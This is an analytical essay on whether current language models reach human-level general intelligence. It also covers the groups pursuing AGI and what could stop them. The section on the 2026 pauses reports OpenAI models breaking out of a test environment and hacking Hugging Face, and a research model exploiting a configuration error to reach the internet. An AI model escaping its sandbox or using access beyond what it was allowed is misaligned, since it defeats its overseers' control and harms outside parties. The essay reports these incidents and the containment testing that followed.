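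Most LLMs also stop learning when training ends, so they keep what they pick up during a task only as long as it stays in the text they are working with. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away when they make a mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student. No set of instructions would let the tenth student play well. Astra's results suggest that notes and preserved reasoning are enough for a game that people can finish in twenty minutes. It's much less clear that they are enough for a job, where an employee becomes more useful over months by learning many small things she could not write down.

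The same distinction matters for sample efficiency. LLMs train on far more words than a child hears, but after training, Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people did. Under Chollet's definition, the training would still count against it.

The reliability of AI systems remains uneven. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its newest model answered 62.5 per cent of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91 per cent chance of being right on each attempt at each question would get about the same result. But it is more likely that the model is right every time on some questions and often wrong on others, which is worse for a user who can't tell which are which.

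LeCun has argued that such errors are built into the method. If each piece of text has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n pieces stays correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of making no errors is 37 per cent for a thousand pieces and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. But models trained by reinforcement learning correct themselves, and a checker such as Lean catches many of the mistakes they miss. A 17-million-line proof would be practically impossible if the formula described these models accurately. The formula better describes work where nothing reveals a mistake until much later.

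### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun's broader argument is that text contains too little information about the world. In 2024 he assumed that a large model trains on 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes in all. A four-year-old, he estimated, has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million fibres in her optic nerves, each carrying 10 bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

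That is 58 times as much as the text, which LeCun rounded to 50. The multiplication is right, but 10 bytes a second per fibre is probably too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pigs' retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so each fibre carries about 1.2 bytes a second. LeCun has since used 1 byte, which gives the child about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. A more recent model that trains on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each gets 9 × 10^13 bytes. The two amounts are roughly equal, so the claim that the child gets far more data no longer holds.

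A count of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 120 megabytes. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful, because a learner can only discover structure in data that is partly predictable. But children born blind receive none of the data in his calculation and still develop general intelligence. Video is also plentiful, since people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about half an hour, as LeCun himself says. If machines are missing something that children get from vision, it is more likely to be a way of learning from such data than the data itself.

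LeCun proposes a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes computation on details such as the movement of leaves, so he wants one that turns each scene into a more abstract description and predicts the next description. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested this. The network learned from more than a million hours of video, then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that its training had not included. This is encouraging, but the method does not yet learn like a child either, since a million hours is about sixty times a four-year-old's waking life.

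LeCun has underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes this down. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. ARC Prize also found that Astra built something like world models of its games, recording the positions of objects and the rules for moving them in a shorthand of its own. LeCun can still argue that a coloured grid with exact rules is far simpler than a kitchen. A robot that learned housework mainly from a language model would be strong evidence against him.

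### Imitation and experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system that learns from human records will have difficulty going beyond what humans know, and that the supply of good records is running out. They want agents that act in the world and learn from the consequences in one continuous stream of experience, instead of in short conversations. The agents' rewards would come from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

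Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The essay's more recent example is AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error in Lean. Reinforcement learning on tasks with definite answers is already a form of learning from experience, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports Silver and Sutton, though Claude first learned from human text.

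In an interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton went further and called LLMs a dead end. He said that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He argued that a model that only continues text has no goal in the world, so no outcome can show that it was wrong. This argument fits pre-training better than it fits later training that rewards working programs or correct proofs, because there the model has a goal and gets feedback on whether it reached it. Sutton also thinks that understanding how a squirrel learns would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. His strongest point is that a squirrel keeps learning, while the weights of most LLMs do not change after training.

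Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving, thinks animals don't meet Sutton's standard either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has prepared it to, and Karpathy describes pre-training as a crude substitute for that preparation. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he compares LLMs to ghosts because they are a kind of statistical summary of human writing. He expects them to remain a different sort of mind from an animal's, though engineers may make them more animal-like over time.

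Karpathy also objects on practical grounds. In October 2025 he said that AGI was still about a decade away because models could not remember what people told them from one day to the next or use a computer well enough, among other gaps. Some of these gaps have since narrowed. His experience at Tesla had also taught him that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about as much work as the one before. This objection is harder to dismiss, because METR's curve gives a much shorter time horizon at 99 per cent reliability than at 50.

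### What would count as human-level

The most careful published case for Brockman's view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. They say it does not require perfection or expertise in everything, since no person has either, and that it does not require a body or a human-like way of thinking. Some object that AI systems learn inefficiently, and they reply that the time taken to acquire an ability does not affect whether a person or system has it.

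They also appeal to Turing's test. In an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), people exchanged messages with a human and a machine for five minutes and then said which they thought was the human. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, people chose it 73 per cent of the time, which is much better than Turing had predicted. But five minutes of small talk tests very little of what people can do, and passing for a human is a skill in itself.

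Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. He wants a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he says that current ones lack continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. They can win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad but fail at elementary problems when the wording changes. He also wants creativity that goes beyond solving problems people have set. One of his tests is to train a system on what was known in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Claude's part in the Riemann proof does not meet this standard, because Riemann supplied the question, but it makes it harder to argue that such systems have no creativity at all.

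Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with a score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test separately for ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and score each out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
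| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models score zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this gap by letting models work with very long texts. Newer models would probably score higher on reasoning and vision. The equal weights are a choice, however, and they allow a system to score 90 points without storing any long-term memories. The test also leaves out physical skills such as cooking, so a system could get a perfect score without them.

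A large part of the dispute is therefore about whether to compare function or mechanism. Chen and colleagues judge machines by what they can do. When Karpathy calls LLMs ghosts, or Sutton complains that they imitate people, they are mostly describing how the systems came to work and how they differ from animals. Someone can accept all of this and still think that the systems do much of what natural intelligence does. An LLM is plainly a poor replica of the mechanism, since it has fixed weights and no spiking neurons, and its training is very unlike an animal's early development.

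The dispute is also about where to set the threshold for "human-level" intelligence. Astra can learn a strange game about as well as a person, but it has no body with which to learn to plumb a bathroom. Both facts are fairly clear, and more experiments will not settle whether such a machine qualifies. If general intelligence is defined broadly as the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones, current systems can do a substantial part of what natural general intelligence does, but not all of it.

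The remaining disagreements are factual. LeCun predicts that systems built around language models will not learn to act competently in the physical world, and the performance of robots will show whether he is right. Nobody yet knows how much practice on problems with checkable answers improves judgement on problems without them, or whether a model can make up for fixed weights by keeping notes. If a model with fixed weights improved as much over a year in an unfamiliar job as a good new employee does, Sutton's objection would apply only to how the model improved and no longer to its abilities.

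## Who is trying, and what could stop them

Several companies say openly that they want to build general intelligence, but a serious attempt also needs resources on roughly the scale of the task and a method that could work. The bar for the method is low, because requiring people to know beforehand that it works would rule out serious attempts at anything new. There should be some evidence of progress and no convincing proof that the method must fail.

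The resources needed depend on the method. A method that learned as efficiently as the brain would need about 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for a person's first 32 years. That much computing would cost roughly $2 million on rented AI chips, which a university department might manage. Nobody can rerun evolution, which she puts at 10^41 FLOP. A small group can therefore be making a serious attempt if it has good reason to expect a very efficient method, though it might have to pay for thousands of failed experiments first.

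### Surveys of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project. Baum searched the web and went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. The largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project.

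Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. The field had hardly changed in size since 2017. The original count for that year was 45, but the 2020 survey searched more places, including a database of companies and a site where programmers share code, and this wider search raised the 2017 total to 70. Of those 70 projects, 57 were still active in 2020.

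The count used a generous definition of an active project. A project qualified if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a website update that showed no progress. Most projects had no more than about 30 full-time staff. The list included the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R, Lenat's Cyc and Wang's reasoning system. Fitzgerald and her co-authors left out deep-learning projects that didn't explicitly aim at AGI, because there were too many to survey individually. They also excluded many projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

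The surveys are therefore good evidence that dozens of groups had this aim, but much weaker evidence of how many could achieve it. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Markram's Blue Brain. Both brain projects have since ended, while the two companies have grown much larger.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. The physicist Anthony Aguirre later listed nine companies in *Who's Involved?*: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He counted only companies that had said they intended to build AGI or superintelligence, so his total can't be compared with the earlier ones.

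### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to trying to build AGI directly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) collects similar statements from other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta. Musk describes xAI's overarching goal as building "a good AGI" to understand the universe. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

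Anthropic is a less obvious case. Aguirre notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and had written about "powerful AI" without explicitly saying that he wanted to build it. The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares, is clearer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

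Companies have reasons to exaggerate their ambitions. Fortune (2025) reported that some academics see the talk of AGI as a way to capture attention. In *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About*, Gizmodo called AGI an almost universal goal of the industry but asked whether companies were about to drop the term. That wouldn't matter much here, because a company that trains one model to write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions is aiming at general ability whatever it calls the result.

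### Where the money goes

The largest sums in the news are a poor guide to how much people spend on general intelligence. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) put the biggest data-centre operators' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, but part of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. OpenAI, one of the biggest users, committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026.

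Anthropic's prospectus gives a better idea of how a laboratory divides its spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked out these figures for the first half of 2026, some of them estimates:

| Use of computation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion |
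| Total | $8.95 billion |

Not all of the largest item goes to general intelligence, because it includes employees' own use of Claude and presumably some research that just makes the product cheaper to run. Still, a company that only wanted to sell its existing model would not spend two and a half times as much on this item as on serving its customers. In six months Anthropic spent nearly nine times as much on it as the Human Brain Project received in ten years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

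The largest laboratories have both the aim and the resources to make a serious attempt at replicating the function of natural intelligence. Nobody is spending close to as much on emulating a brain or rerunning evolution.

### Groups that want machines to learn more like animals

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI trains world models. LeCun still calls LLMs a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In September 2026 his co-founder Michael Rabbat said that AMI was still at the research stage. It had no plans to announce products or a timetable, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

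David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London and has reportedly raised about a billion dollars. He wants to build the kind of agent he and Sutton recommended in their essay.

The Thousand Brains Project stays closest to biology. The engineer Jeff Hawkins and his company Numenta launched it in 2024, and it later became a separate non-profit. Hawkins thinks the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, which each learn models of whole objects as the senses move over them and then vote on what the object is. The project's free software, Monty, has modules that work this way. For example, it learns a cup by moving a sensor across the surface and storing what it detects at each position. The project began with a few million dollars, partly from the Gates Foundation.

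World Labs is sometimes grouped with these. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, founded it in 2024 to build models that turn pictures into three-dimensional scenes, which can be used to train robots. The chip maker AMD has agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, according to InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026). World Labs has resources, but its stated aim is spatial skill, not general intelligence.

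All of these groups are much smaller than the LLM laboratories. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of all AMI's funding in about ten days. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, based on the rounds FutureSearch lists, and that would cover ten or eleven weeks of Anthropic's spending.

A billion dollars is still a lot of money for research, and it would be plenty if LeCun or Silver is right that a better method needs much less data. I count AMI and Ineffable Intelligence as serious attempts on a generous reading of the method test, because each founder's earlier work produced systems that learned a lot without human text.

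The Thousand Brains Project aims to replicate evolved natural intelligence, but it has enough resources to do so only if machines can learn as efficiently as brains do.

### What researchers think of the method

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune cited this as support for LeCun's view that bigger LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence.

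The result weakens confidence that the method will work more than it weakens the claim that it could. Nearly a quarter of respondents did not call success unlikely, and a serious attempt doesn't need better odds than that. The question was also about scaling up what existed at the time. Laboratories have since relied increasingly on reinforcement learning and on letting models work longer on each problem, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is scaling or a new approach. The survey also came before the results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis, so some respondents might answer differently now.

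When the panel asked about priorities, about 77 per cent of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. But about 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. Most of these researchers would rather work on something else, but they would not stop the minority who want to build AGI, who are numerous enough to staff several companies.

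### Calls for a ban or a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing machines that greatly outperform all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

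The statement has no legal force. Even if governments adopted it word for word, it would ban superintelligence but not a machine that only equals a person, though a cautious government might set the limit much lower. The ban would also end if its two conditions were met, so in principle it is a delay of unknown length.

A ban would be easier to enforce in some ways than people assume, because the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. But a limit on computation alone would gradually stop working. If better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, as the retrospective on Cotra's report suggests, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A lasting ban would also have to cover research on algorithms, which is much harder to police. Prohibitions can last. Nobody is known to have cloned a human, although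 scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But human cloning never promised the revenue that AI already brings in.

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the development of the most advanced models, rather than for a ban. His proposal included outside evaluators working inside the companies and coordination across the industry. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but won't slow down by itself. Slowing down alone would be hard while the company is telling investors that it must build self-improving AI before its rivals do. Even if every company agreed to Amodei's proposal, they would still pursue the same goal, but more slowly.

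OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attempt to build AGI would therefore continue, with the other project leading it.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs had continued or resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

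A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company now bars internet access while training its most advanced models. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work, as its *Our latest work* shows.

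Together the two pauses lasted less than a month. They show that a laboratory will stop for a while despite real losses, but each time OpenAI had a specific fault to repair and resumed once it had done so. A much longer pause would be more likely if a model misbehaved and nobody could find a fix. That could happen, since the companies have not shown that they know how to control an AGI. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) found no explicit strategy from Anthropic for ensuring such control, although it credited the company with regularly updating its research and planning. During a long pause, a rival whose own model had not misbehaved might carry on.

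### Governments

Governments could do more than any company to stop the attempt, but the main ones have mostly chosen to regulate it or encourage it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 California law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Neither law bans building AGI. The United States government's action plan of July 2025 described AI as a race that America had to win, and China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy.

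Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government AGI project in 2020 and concluded that governments would probably regulate private projects. If one government banned these projects, companies elsewhere could continue. A ban in the United States alone would still probably cause a substantial delay, because companies elsewhere currently have less money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and American export controls have limited the chips those firms can buy. To stop the attempt, at least the United States and China would have to agree on a ban, and each would have to be able to check that the other was keeping to it.

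### Money, chips and power

Shortages could slow the laboratories down without anyone deciding to. If the computation available for training grows by a factor g each year, the time needed for it to grow by a factor F is

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

Nobody knows how much more computation AGI would take, if more computation would do it at all. Suppose it takes a thousand times as much as the largest run so far:

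| Growth per year | Time to reach a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5 times (the recent rate) | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 times | 10 years |
| 1.4 times | 21 years |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if budgets stopped growing and only better chips added computation. Even then, the delay would be less than two decades, and better algorithms would shorten it. A shortage can stop the attempt only if the requirement is far larger than assumed here, or if the present method can't replicate natural intelligence with any amount of computation.

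Money looks like the limit that AI companies could reach soonest. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed contracts for about $800 billion of computing. The five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand, enough for about fifteen months of those payments. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors have since become more nervous. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide fall in AI shares in October and says some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Yet Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing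 opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic's share sale could raise up to $100 billion, while OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

A crash could bankrupt some of these companies, but it would leave their data centres, chips and published research for others to buy or use cheaply. Funders cut AI budgets sharply in the 1970s and late 1980s after disappointing results, and researchers returned to the subject each time. This time, the product already earns money. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so it could pay for some research even if investors left.

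Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that production in 2025 was limited by high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Manufacturers are expanding quickly, and the computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But demand may be growing faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Since Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for customers and research, a shortage might tempt it to sell computation that it would otherwise use to train its next model.

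Electricity sets a firmer limit on the present rate of growth. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, after roughly tripling it two years in a row. If it kept tripling every year, it would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the whole United States. More efficient chips would let computation grow faster than the power supply, but growth in power has to slow within a few years. The laboratories would then have to rely more on better algorithms.

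A sudden loss of supply would do more damage than a gradual shortage. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, and a war or blockade there could cut off new chips for years. The chips already in data centres would keep working for some time, so research could continue, but companies would have to make progress with roughly the computing power they already had.
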